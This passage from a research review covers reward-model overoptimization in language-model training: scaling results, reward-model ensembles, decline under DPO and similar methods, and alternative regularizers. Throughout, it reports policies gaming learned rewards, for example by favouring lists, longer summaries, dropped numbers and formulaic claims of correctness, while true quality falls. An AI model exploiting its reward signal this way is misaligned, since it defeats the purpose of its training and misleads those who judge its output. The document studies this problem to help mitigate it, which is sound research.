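With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size learned almost nothing. Their validation loss, which measures how badly a model predicts choices it has not seen, stayed close to the value for random guessing, and optimizing against them barely improved the gold reward. Above that threshold, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. The larger models did not need substantially less data to reach the threshold, but the team cautions that this may be an artefact of the set-up, since it contradicted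 some of their other internal findings.

One possible explanation was that the reward models needed more training steps, not more data. With 64 comparisons in each step, 2,000 comparisons amount to only about 31 steps. The team therefore trained some reward models on the same 2,000 comparisons four times over, and others once on 8,000 different ones:

| Training data | Validation loss |
| --- | --- |
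| Guessing at random | 0.693 |
| 2,000 comparisons, used once | 0.686 |
| 2,000 comparisons, used four times | 0.684 |
| 8,000 comparisons, used once | 0.655 |

Repeating the data made no difference to the gold reward after optimization, but training for the same number of steps on new comparisons led to a substantially higher gold reward. The reward models did not have enough information about the gold model's preferences.

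The team plotted α and β for best-of-n sampling against the amount of data, but the coefficients varied less regularly than in the sweep over reward-model size, and the team found no trend clear enough to state as a law. They could say that more comparisons would help, but not how much further a developer could optimize after collecting twice as many. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) later reused the gold-model design to look for that relation.

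The team also suspected that a reward model's size and amount of training data might matter only through their effect on its validation loss. If so, two reward models with the same loss would be equally robust to optimization, even if one was large and trained on little data and the other was small and trained on a lot. This would be useful because the loss is much easier to measure than a whole curve. The team compared the loss with the gold reward at n = 1,000 and found what they describe as weak evidence for the idea.

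### Larger policies peak at about the same distance

The team compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, both optimized against the 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy wrote better responses from the start and gained less from optimization. Both policies reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL divergence, although a more capable policy might be expected to find a reward model's weaknesses sooner. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same for both. A repeat with a 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results.

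The result surprised the team. They suggest that training against a reward model mainly reweights what the reference policy already does, and that a larger policy starts from a more accurate imitation of the human-written answers. But two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend, and they list the question for further study.

Raychev and colleagues found something different with judges that reason before they answer. They trained policies of four sizes against a 4-billion-parameter judge of this kind for about 460 steps. The two smallest policies reached their best gold ratings near the end of training, and the 4-billion-parameter policy did so at around step 320. The 8-billion-parameter policy reached the highest peak, at around step 130, but was also the first to decline.

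The two results use different measures of the amount of optimization, so they do not directly contradict each other. A larger policy could peak after fewer steps but at the same KL divergence if it moved further with each step. In the 2022 experiment, however, the larger policy moved less far in the same number of steps. The training methods and the judges also differed, so the similar peaks found in 2022 may not occur in newer set-ups.

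### PPO travels further for the same gain

Each method gave consistent curves against the KL divergence, but the two sets of curves had very different scales. Like Stiennon and colleagues, the team found that PPO needed a larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same improvement. PPO also needed a far larger divergence to overoptimize by the same amount.

The team's explanation is that best-of-n sampling searches close to the reference policy, since it only chooses among responses that this policy generated. Its KL divergence grows with the logarithm of n. Each PPO step builds on the changes from previous steps, and without a KL penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of this movement may be unrelated to the reward, such as a shift towards British spelling.

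A KL limit that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide for another. In the invented examples, PPO is best stopped at 20 nats, but at that distance best-of-n sampling would have lost most of its gain. The team advises against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods optimize.

The researchers also tried using proxy reward to measure the amount of optimization, because both methods directly increase it. The curves for the two methods looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward. However, PPO initially needed a larger increase in proxy reward to reach the same gold reward, and it later peaked at a higher gold reward than best-of-n sampling.

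### A KL penalty works like stopping early

Developers commonly add a KL penalty to keep the policy in the region where the reward model is reliable. The team tested this with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each, using several strengths of penalty. With a stronger penalty, the policy settled closer to the reference policy, but the gold reward at any distance was the same whatever the penalty. A developer could have got the same gold reward by training without a penalty and stopping at that distance.

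The penalty increased the proxy reward at a given distance but not the gold reward. This widened the gap between the two and made the proxy reward a more misleading guide to quality, so the team left the penalty out of their other experiments. They add that the result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

PPO limits the size of each update, which also slows the policy's movement away from the reference policy. This limit appeared to lead to less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty did, and the team does not know why.

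Later work has mostly been consistent with the 2022 result. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the design with newer models, using OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and smaller Qwen3 models as the proxies. When the proxies scored responses without reasoning first, the policies' proxy rewards rose while their gold rewards eventually fell, as in 2022. They tried a KL penalty but left it out of their main experiments because they saw no improvement in performance.

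In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) note that some recent projects have dropped the penalty for tasks where a simple rule can check the answer, but warn that this is riskier when the reward comes from a learned model. In their experiments on summarizing Reddit posts, they got better results by resetting the reference policy during training, so that the penalty measured distance from a more recent version of the policy. The equivalence with early stopping may therefore apply only to a penalty with a fixed reference policy.

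### Where the formulas did not fit

The team could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy reward. Bai and colleagues had found that reward rose roughly linearly with d, and the proxy rewards in this experiment also looked nearly linear at larger distances. But they curved at small distances, and a straight line fitted to the best-of-n scores predicted further points badly. Fitting the gold-reward formulas to the proxy scores gave much lower values of β for best-of-n sampling, as expected for a score that keeps rising. For both methods, these fits underestimated proxy rewards at larger distances.

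The experiment produced a good formula for the gold reward, which is normally unavailable, but not for the proxy reward. This limits what a developer can do with the formulas. With a reliable formula for the proxy reward, a developer could predict the gap between the two scores, and perhaps notice when a training run had left the expected path.

The curves are also averages over many prompts, and a single prompt can behave quite differently. The team gives the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" as an example. The 1.2-billion-parameter policy wrote the answers, and the 12-million-parameter proxy chose among them.

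| n | Answer with the highest proxy reward | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A rambling passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
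| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy reward never falls as n grows, but the gold reward rises, falls and rises again. The correct answer, a sponge, is selected at n = 10 and then replaced by a series of wrong ones. A developer who knew the n at which the average gold reward peaked would still not know whether that n was a good choice for this question. Even the gold reward is unreliable here, since the gold model scored the pothole slightly above the sponge.

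## Whether several reward models together prevent the decline (2023 onward)

A larger reward model postpones the decline, but it has to start from a larger pretrained language model, which is expensive. Training several reward models of the same size and combining their scores is cheaper, and the hope is that a response that exploits one of them will not also score highly on the rest. In an online discussion of the 2022 results, one of the authors was doubtful about such ensembles. The author had run few experiments of this kind, but guessed that the naive version, in which each reward model is trained on a different split or shuffling of the same data, would do badly. The author added that something more elaborate might work.

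Two studies tested the idea in 2023. One found that ensembles practically eliminated overoptimization, and the other found that they only reduced it.

### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning several scores into one reward:

Mean: R = average of the scores

Worst case: R = lowest of the scores

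Variance-penalized: R = average of the scores − λ × variance of the scores

The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and λ sets how heavily disagreement counts. An invented example with five reward models and λ = 0.5 shows how the rules differ:

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalized |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.0, 1.2, 0.8, 1.0, 4.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.87 |
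| B | 1.3, 1.2, 1.4, 1.3, 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.30 |
| C | 2.9, 3.0, 3.1, 3.0, 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.00 |

One reward model scores response A far higher than the other four do, probably by mistake. The mean rule ranks A above B because the one very high score outweighs the four ordinary ones. The two cautious rules rank B above A. But if C is a poor response that all five models overrate, it ranks first under every rule.

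The cautious rules also need scores that are comparable between models. Since training fixes only the differences between a model's scores, one model might score every response to a prompt 5 points lower than the others. That doesn't change which response has the highest mean, but the worst-case rule would use only that model's scores and ignore the other four. To prevent this, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, added a small term to the training objective that pulls the two scores in each preference pair towards a sum of zero.

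### Ensembles trained on a gold model's labels

Coste and colleagues recreated the 2022 experiment with open models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the gold model had 7 billion, and the proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. The gold model labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In a second version of the data, they flipped a quarter of the labels because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

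Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same data. They differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting values of the layer that outputs the score. This setup is close to the naive version that the 2022 author expected to do badly.

Even these small differences affected how well a reward model resisted overoptimization. Among five models with 44 million parameters, the one with the highest validation loss was not overoptimized, while others with lower losses were. The losses were close together, but the result counts against the 2022 suggestion that a reward model's loss might determine its robustness. It also supports using ensembles, since a developer can't tell in advance which reward model will be robust.

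The team ran best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats. Generating and scoring that many answers to 1,000 prompts took about 700 GPU-hours. With a quarter of the labels flipped, the gold reward eventually declined under the mean rule, but not under the worst-case or variance-penalized rule. Clean labels provided a weaker test, because the team found it hard to observe best-of-n overoptimization without label noise.

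The abstract reports an improvement in gold reward of up to 70%, while the results section reports about 75% with flipped labels and about 30% with clean ones. These figures compare the ensembles with the average result of using each member alone. They apply to all three rules, so most of the gain came from having several reward models, and the choice of rule mattered less. Percentage improvements are hard to interpret on a scale with no natural zero, so a comparison on each prompt is easier to read. With 44-million-parameter reward models and flipped labels, the ensemble's answer had a higher gold score than the single model's answer about 58% of the time under each rule.

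The rule mattered more under PPO. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the ensemble's answer beat the single model's, with flipped labels:

| Size of each reward model | Best-of-n, mean | Best-of-n, variance-penalized | PPO, mean | PPO, variance-penalized |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 million | 57.7 | 61.3 | 50.8 | 59.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3 | 73.8 | 56.2 | 63.1 |

With the smallest reward models, PPO against the mean of five scores was hardly better than PPO against one.

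Without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced the decline under PPO but did not prevent it. Adding a penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it with no noticeable loss of gold reward. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, and the policy then improved much less. With the small penalty, the ensembles also remained stable when the team extended training from 3,000 steps to 10,000. In the 2022 experiment, a KL penalty had worked like early stopping, so the small penalty may simply have stopped the policy before it reached a decline that the ensemble had postponed.

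Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the five reward models disagreed during PPO. With flipped labels, the variance of their scores grew about two and a half times when the policy optimized the mean, but by about 20% under the variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean had evidently moved towards responses like A, which some of the reward models overrate.

The published samples include answers to a request for the airport closest to Seattle. The PPO policy trained against a single reward model kept repeating that Seattle–Tacoma was a major hub. The policies trained with the cautious rules avoided most of this repetition, but one put the airport about 43 miles away and the other about 70. The actual distance from the city centre is about 14 miles. An ensemble can't correct such an error if none of its members has learned the distance.

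Other researchers looked for ensembles that need less computation. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, gave one reward model three output layers, so that it produces three scores with little more computation than one. With PPO, training against this model reached about the same gold reward as training against three separate reward models, while the gold reward from an ordinary single model rose and then fell. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews further variants, including one that averages the parameters of several reward models to make a single model. The merged model takes no more computation to run than one of its members, but it gives only one score, so training can't penalize disagreement between scores.

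### Ensembles trained on human labels

Eisenstein and colleagues at Google trained their reward models on human annotations. Their tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, continuing conversations as a helpful assistant, and summarizing news articles without factual errors.

They also made their reward models more varied by pretraining the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five versions at each size differed only in their random seed, which also determined the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each version five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. A *pretrain ensemble* combines five reward models with different pretraining, while a *finetune ensemble* combines five that share their pretraining, as in Coste and colleagues' ensembles.

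The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on comparisons not used in training. For Reddit summaries, the largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when scoring many responses, they often gave different responses the highest score. When two of them scored the same 64 summaries, their top choice matched 43% of the time if they shared their pretraining and 26% if they did not.

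Each reward model also overestimated the quality of its own choices. By its own scores, choosing the best of 64 summaries improved the average by 2.21 points over a random summary. The gain was 1.96 points when scored by reward models with the same pretraining and 1.68 when scored by those with different pretraining. A second reward model therefore reveals less of the overestimate if it shares its pretraining with the first. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that Bai and colleagues' earlier comparison of two reward models may have understated overoptimization for this reason.

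To evaluate the results, the team trained a still larger T5 reward model on the same preference data. At n = 64, with the largest proxies and the mean rule, this model scored the selected summary higher than one from the reference policy for 90% of posts with a pretrain ensemble, 87.3% with a finetune ensemble and 85.3% with a single reward model. The mean rule usually did about as well as the cautious rules or better, and the worst-case rule generally did worse.

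At n = 64 the policy is only 3.2 nats from the reference policy, so this test applied only light optimization. Reinforcement learning moved the policies much further. The next table gives the judge's average score for Reddit summaries, with 220-million-parameter reward models and ensembles that used the mean rule. A smaller KL penalty means stronger optimization.

| KL penalty | Single reward model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
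| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | −0.97 | −0.96 | −0.96 |
| 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
| 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |

The scores in all three columns rise and then fall as the penalty weakens. The pretrain ensemble peaks slightly higher and at a weaker penalty, and its score falls less afterwards. With larger reward models, the pretrain ensembles' scores were still rising at the weakest penalty the team tried.

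Those scores may be too favourable, because the judge was trained on the same preferences as the proxies. The team therefore also used Google's PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those preferences, to compare the answers. These comparisons showed more overoptimization, with policies winning less often as they moved further from the reference policy.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for specific patterns that the policies had learned. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were lists. After training against the pretrain ensemble, about 50% of the policy's answers were lists. Three of the ensemble's five members, each used alone, produced about the same percentage.

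During training, Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they shared with the original post. The preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, but training greatly amplified the difference. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid factual errors. The ensemble rewarded these changes in both tasks because all its members did.

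According to the team, members of an ensemble disagree usefully about borderline cases but not about responses very unlike their training data. Optimization can push a policy toward responses on which all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Their scores then agree, as they do for response C, so a penalty on disagreement has almost no effect.

Shared errors can come from the language model that the reward models start from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. The researchers scored every word in the models' vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based reward models tended to favour words about individual achievement and freedom, while Gemma-based ones favoured words about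 love and relationships. In one pair from the same developer, trained on the same preferences, the Gemma version scored variants of "Love" highest and the Llama version scored variants of "Freedom" highest. The researchers found similar differences in the underlying language models, and the differences persisted when they trained their own reward models on identical data. Five reward models built on Llama would probably share Llama's leaning, even with different random seeds.

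Reward models can also share errors that come from their preference data, and varying the base model doesn't remove these. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examines superficial features of responses, such as length, that reward models favour too much. On average, these features had a correlation of +0.36 with the models' preferences but −0.12 with people's, and the models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of the evaluations. The paper traces the problem to the data used to train popular reward models, so any ensemble trained on those data is likely to have the same problem.

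### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Both found that ensembles beat single reward models, and that the true score could still fall if the policy moved far enough under reinforcement learning. Coste and colleagues concluded that a cautious rule and a small KL penalty together solve the problem, but Eisenstein and colleagues did not.

Greater variety among the reward models can't explain why Coste and colleagues got the more optimistic result. The models in their ensembles shared the same pretraining, and ensembles of that kind did worse in the Google experiments than ensembles of separately pretrained models.

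The labels are a likelier explanation. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, so the mistakes did not consistently favour long answers or any other feature. Reward models that learn from random mistakes tend to make different errors from one another, and an ensemble handles such errors well. Human preferences can contain consistent tendencies, such as the slight preference for longer summaries, that every model in the ensemble learns.

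The amount of overoptimization measured also depends on the judge. In Coste and colleagues' experiment, the gold model both supplied the labels and judged the results. If it scored lists too highly, the proxies would learn to reward lists, and the gold model would then count the extra lists as an improvement. The results with PaLM 2 suggest this concern is justified, because measured overoptimization was greater with a judge that had not been trained on the proxies' preference data than with one that had.

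The last difference is the length of training. Coste and colleagues recorded gold reward and KL divergence during a run, while Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for each KL penalty until it had roughly converged. They point out that a policy partway through a run may not yet have reached the highest proxy reward possible at its KL divergence, so it may not have fully exploited the reward model. This is probably the weakest of the three explanations, because Coste and colleagues' ensembles also remained effective in the run of 10,000 steps. The studies differ in all three ways, and neither shows how much each difference contributes.

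### What averaging can cancel

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) gives a theorem on the limit of what averaging more reward models can achieve. It assumes that n reward models are drawn independently from the same training process, for example by repeating the training with new random seeds, and that a policy optimizes their mean as well as possible under a fixed KL penalty. Let r̄ be the average score a response would receive if the training were repeated endlessly. As n grows, the policy's true reward approaches that of a policy optimized for r̄, and the expected gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n.

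If r̄ equals the true reward, a large enough ensemble is almost as good as the true reward, but if r̄ is biased, adding members only brings the policy closer to the one the biased reward would produce.

The proof first shows that if two reward functions are close, policies optimized for them have similar true rewards. It then uses the fact that the mean of n independent scores typically lies within a distance of order 1/√n of r̄. A developer would therefore need four times as many reward models to halve the guaranteed gap.

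The errors that ensemble members share depend on what varies between their training runs. If only the random seed varies, the members share every systematic mistake that comes from the preference data and the base model, and adding more members will never remove those mistakes. Pretraining each member separately, as Eisenstein and colleagues did, makes some of them independent.

The guarantee also weakens quickly as optimization gets stronger, which is when developers would most need it. The theorem's bound contains a constant that in the worst case equals exp(2B/k)/k, where B is the largest size a reward can have and k is the strength of the KL penalty. A lower k allows stronger optimization. With B = 3, the constant is about 400 for k = 1 and about 330,000 for k = 0.5. These are worst cases, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not run experiments with ensembles.

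Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for ensembles of ordinary size. Suppose that each of J reward models has errors with variance σ², and that the errors of two members have an average correlation of ρ. Then:

variance of the mean's error = σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

Averaging five reward models with independent errors reduces the error variance to 20% of a single model's. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 60%, and adding more models cannot reduce it below 50%.

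The expected disagreement, measured as the variance of the scores around their mean, is

σ² × (1 − ρ) × (J − 1)/J

When the reward models' errors are more correlated, their average score is less reliable, but the models also disagree less. A variance penalty, which penalizes this disagreement, therefore gives the least protection when the models share most of their errors.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that the scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If five models all score a response close to 3, its true value could be 3, or it could be 1 with all five models overrating it by about 2. Telling these cases apart requires information from outside the ensemble or an assumption about how the errors arise.

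### Tests with more varied judges

Afrin and Shihab measured how much independent information real judges provide. The errors in an ensemble of four were so strongly correlated that the four provided only about as much information as 1.5 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise this figure above about 1.8. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because the researchers measured errors against another learned judge, and any mistake by that judge looks like an error shared by all four.

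They also ran best-of-n sampling with n = 32 on 120 grade-school maths problems, where they could check the answers exactly. A very small language model wrote the answers, and at least one of the 32 was correct for about 37% of the problems. The mean of five judges selected a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, compared with 7.5% for the judge that had done best on separate problems. The other ways of combining the scores, including the worst-case rule and a penalty on disagreement, reached between 9.2% and 10.8%, and none was reliably better than the mean. The ensembles gained about 3 percentage points over the average single judge, but they still failed to select a correct answer for most of the problems that had one.

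Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested a more varied ensemble under much stronger optimization. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on grade-school maths problems without using the known answers in the reward. They gave a language model each solution with the question "Is the answer correct?" and used the logarithm of the probability it assigned to "Yes" as the reward.

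Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90% when the policy served as its own evaluator. When the researchers kept training far beyond that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic, with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

The researchers then averaged the rewards from four evaluators, which were the policy itself and three models from other developers. Averaging logarithms is already somewhat conservative, because one evaluator that gives "Yes" a very low probability lowers the average sharply. The four models also differed more in their pretraining than Eisenstein and colleagues' five versions of T5 did. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The policy had found patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators rated highly even when the solutions were wrong.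 These evaluators were general language models answering a question, and reward models trained on preferences might behave differently. But the researchers measured success against the correct answers, not with a gold model that might share the evaluators' mistakes.

A small amount of outside information helped much more. When the researchers went back to a single evaluator and included the correct answer in its prompt for 10% of the training problems, accuracy remained stable throughout the long training run. With answers for 1% of the problems, accuracy declined only slightly.

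## The same decline in training without a separate reward model (2024 onward)

An ensemble of reward models still produces a score that the policy can exploit. Direct alignment algorithms don't use such a score and instead train the policy on the preference pairs themselves. They are simpler than reinforcement learning and take less compute, because the policy doesn't generate responses during training and no second model rates them. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and others introduced in 2023. From 2024 on, several groups found that these methods also lead to overoptimization, in which responses get better and then worse.

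### A reward written in terms of the policy

DPO starts from the usual RLHF objective, with a KL penalty of strength k. The best policy for that objective has the form that Ziegler and colleagues had already used in 2019:

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/k) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities for a prompt sum to 1. Nobody can compute it for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. But the formula can also be solved for the reward:

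r(y) = k × ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + k × ln Z

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so the term with Z cancels. For a chosen response A and a rejected response B, the difference, or margin, is

m = k × [ln(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − ln(π(B)/π_ref(B))]

DPO then fits the policy to the annotators' choices just as RLHF fits a reward model to them. The loss for each pair is ln(1 + exp(−m)), the negative logarithm of the probability that A beats B.

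The penalty k determines how far the policy must move to fit a preference. For a margin of 1, which means a 73% chance that A is preferred to B, the ratio of A's probability to B's must grow by a factor of exp(1/k). This factor is about 7 for k = 0.5 and 22,000 for k = 0.1.

This derivation leaves no obvious proxy reward to plot. The natural candidate is the implicit reward, k × ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)), but it changes with every update to the policy, whereas the reward model in RLHF normally stays fixed. Its average over the policy's own responses is also, by definition, k times the KL divergence, so plotting it against the divergence would give a straight line whether the responses were getting better or worse.

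### Three methods and three model sizes

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, therefore plotted only the amount of optimization and a stand-in for true quality. They compared three methods that use the same margin in different losses:

| Method | Loss for a pair with margin m | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | ln(1 + exp(−m)) | A larger margin always lowers the loss |
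| IPO | (m − 1)² | The loss is lowest at a margin of exactly 1 |
| SLiC | the larger of 0 and 1 − m | Margins above 1 bring no further gain |

The policies were Pythia models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, already fine-tuned to summarize Reddit posts. The team trained them for one pass through 92,000 preference pairs, with seven values of k. GPT-4 then compared the policies' summaries of 256 other posts with the summaries in the dataset, and the policies' win rate replaced the gold reward.

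For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. Policies with a weak penalty often did best after training on a quarter of the data. After that, they moved further from the reference policy and their summaries got worse. IPO moved the policy less at a given k and was less prone to the decline. DPO and SLiC showed similar trends when used to train a Gemma model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

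A win rate from 256 comparisons has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so small differences between neighbouring points may be noise. The evidence for the decline is that the curves have the same shape across methods and penalties.

A developer could not have detected the peak from the usual training statistics. For DPO and SLiC, the win rate had little or no correlation with how often the implicit reward ranked a pair correctly. IPO showed a weak correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. The training loss did not track the win rate any better.

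### What the fitted curve establishes

The team fitted the 2022 formula for PPO to the win rates, and its typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. The good fit somewhat surprised them, since direct alignment uses no separate proxy reward.

However, a quadratic in d fit the data about as well. A quadratic in d that passes through zero is the 2022 formula for best-of-n sampling, so these data don't show which of the two 2022 formulas fits better. The quadratic in the divergence was a weak baseline because it is flat near d = 0, where the other two curves can rise.

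The win rate is also an awkward substitute for the gold reward. It can't exceed 100%, and it normally starts above zero because a reference policy wins some comparisons before any optimization, whereas both 2022 formulas start at zero. The values of α and β therefore can't be compared with those from 2022.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, repeated the test with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a gold reward model that labelled the training pairs and judged the summaries. With a weak penalty, k = 0.01, most of the methods they compared peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined. They also drew the 2022 formula through their points. The rise and fall has therefore been reproduced in further experiments, but the evidence for the formula is weaker.

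### A loss with many minima

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss, which depends only on the margins between responses in the data. The data usually contain just two of the many possible responses to each prompt.

They illustrate the problem with a prompt that has three possible responses. One annotator prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody has compared the third with anything. If the reference policy gives the first two equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained policy also gives them equal probability. The probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) meet this condition, and so do (0, 0, 1), though the second case is strictly a limit that a policy can approach but not reach, because zero has no logarithm. The loss is 0.693 per comparison in both cases, even though the second policy gives only the response that nobody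 compared.

More generally, dividing the probabilities of both responses in a pair by the same number leaves their margin unchanged. The freed probability must go to other responses, possibly ones that no annotator has seen. The paper proves that the loss can have infinitely many minima that assign probability to such responses. This can happen whenever preferences conflict, as in the example.

Even when preferences don't conflict, a policy can lower the DPO loss by making the chosen response ten times less likely and the rejected one a thousand times less likely. Researchers often see both probabilities fall during training. Some of this fall is harmless, because the reference policy has usually been trained on the chosen responses, so moving away from it in any direction tends to make them less likely. Rafailov and colleagues plotted the win rate against this fall and found that the win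 rate again rose before it declined.

They also trained a small network on an artificial task with 27 possible sequences of choices, using three example sequences and a single preference. All three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, and repeated runs of DPO distributed it differently. With so little data, this shows only that the problem can occur. Whether training a large language model reaches a bad minimum of the loss also depends on the model and the size of the updates.

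Even in a real language model, the loss is a poor guide to how far the policy has moved. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) describes two DPO runs with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, using k = 0.01 and k = 0.02. From the end of the first pass through the data, their validation losses differed by at most 0.005, but the KL divergence was about three to four times as large with k = 0.01. The formula for the margin can account for most of the difference in divergence. Halving k while doubling the log-ratios gives the same margins but, for modest changes, about four times the divergence. The result therefore doesn't show that either policy moved towards unseen responses.

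### Whether the decline is just overfitting

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes the decline in DPO as overfitting to the training data and treats it as a different problem from exploiting a reward model. But ordinary overfitting should make the policy worse at predicting preferences in pairs held back from training. In experiments on Anthropic's data reported in *Ultra-DPO* (2026), those predictions kept improving as the KL divergence increased, while the win rate peaked and then fell. The early peaks that Rafailov and colleagues found are also hard to explain by memorization, since they came before the policy had gone through the data once.

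*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the fixed data caused the decline. It compared two versions of IPO on four datasets. The offline version trained on fixed preference pairs. In the online version, the policy generated new pairs throughout training, and a preference model trained on the same fixed data chose the better response in each pair. A separate gold preference model evaluated the results.

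Both versions improved and then declined, but the online version reached a higher peak on all four datasets. The offline policies predicted more accurately which of two responses people would prefer, but wrote worse responses. Neither the narrower range of the offline data nor its lower quality convincingly explained the gap, and larger policies did not remove it.

The online version also declines, which suggests that the many minima are only part of the explanation. An online policy gets feedback on the new kinds of response it starts to write, so its loss constrains those responses more. But that feedback comes from an imperfect preference model, so the policy again has a proxy it can exploit.

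*Ultra-DPO* also includes a reinforcement-learning run in which the reward and the win rate rose together throughout, though the run may have ended before the win rate peaked. At comparably small KL divergences, DPO had a higher win rate than reinforcement learning, whereas Tang and colleagues generally found that the online method did better. The two studies used different online algorithms, so it isn't clear which kind of training performs better at small KL divergences.

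### Why model size matters more here

In the experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its reference policy than the larger models did under the same penalties, and its performance began to decline almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimized less, and with IPO it did so little or not at all. In the 2022 experiment, by contrast, policies of two sizes peaked at about the same KL divergence.

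These results are compatible, because in direct alignment the policy is also the implicit reward model. A larger policy is therefore also a larger reward model, and in the 2022 experiments larger reward models delayed the decline. Direct methods can't vary the two sizes separately, so the experiment can't show how much each contributes.

The implicit reward seems to be cruder in small models. Rafailov and colleagues found that response length alone explained more of the variation in the implicit reward in smaller models, and also in policies that had stayed closer to the reference policy. They suggest that a model with limited capacity, or one held close to the reference policy, relies more on simple features. Adding a length penalty changed the curves but did not prevent the decline, so the policies must have been exploiting other features as well.

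### Replacing the KL penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak because it charges too little for making a rare response common. They add a second measure of distance, the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = ½ × Σ π_ref(y) × (π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1)²

Two changes with the same KL divergence show the difference:

| Change in the probability of a response | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
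| --- | --- | --- |
| From 50% to 90% | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| From 0.1% to 10% | 0.37 | 4.9 |

The second change is riskier if the preference data came from the reference policy, because the data would contain very few examples of the rare response. Huang and colleagues prove that a reward model's average error on the new policy's responses is at most roughly √(1 + χ²) times its typical error on the reference policy's responses. This guarantee of the reward model's accuracy therefore weakens as the chi-squared divergence (χ²) grows.

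Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO, replacing the logarithm of π(y)/π_ref(y) with the ratio plus its logarithm. This is equivalent to penalizing both divergences. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and k = 0.1, the best policy under a KL penalty alone can make a response up to about 22,000 times more likely. The combined penalty limits the increase to a factor of roughly 11.

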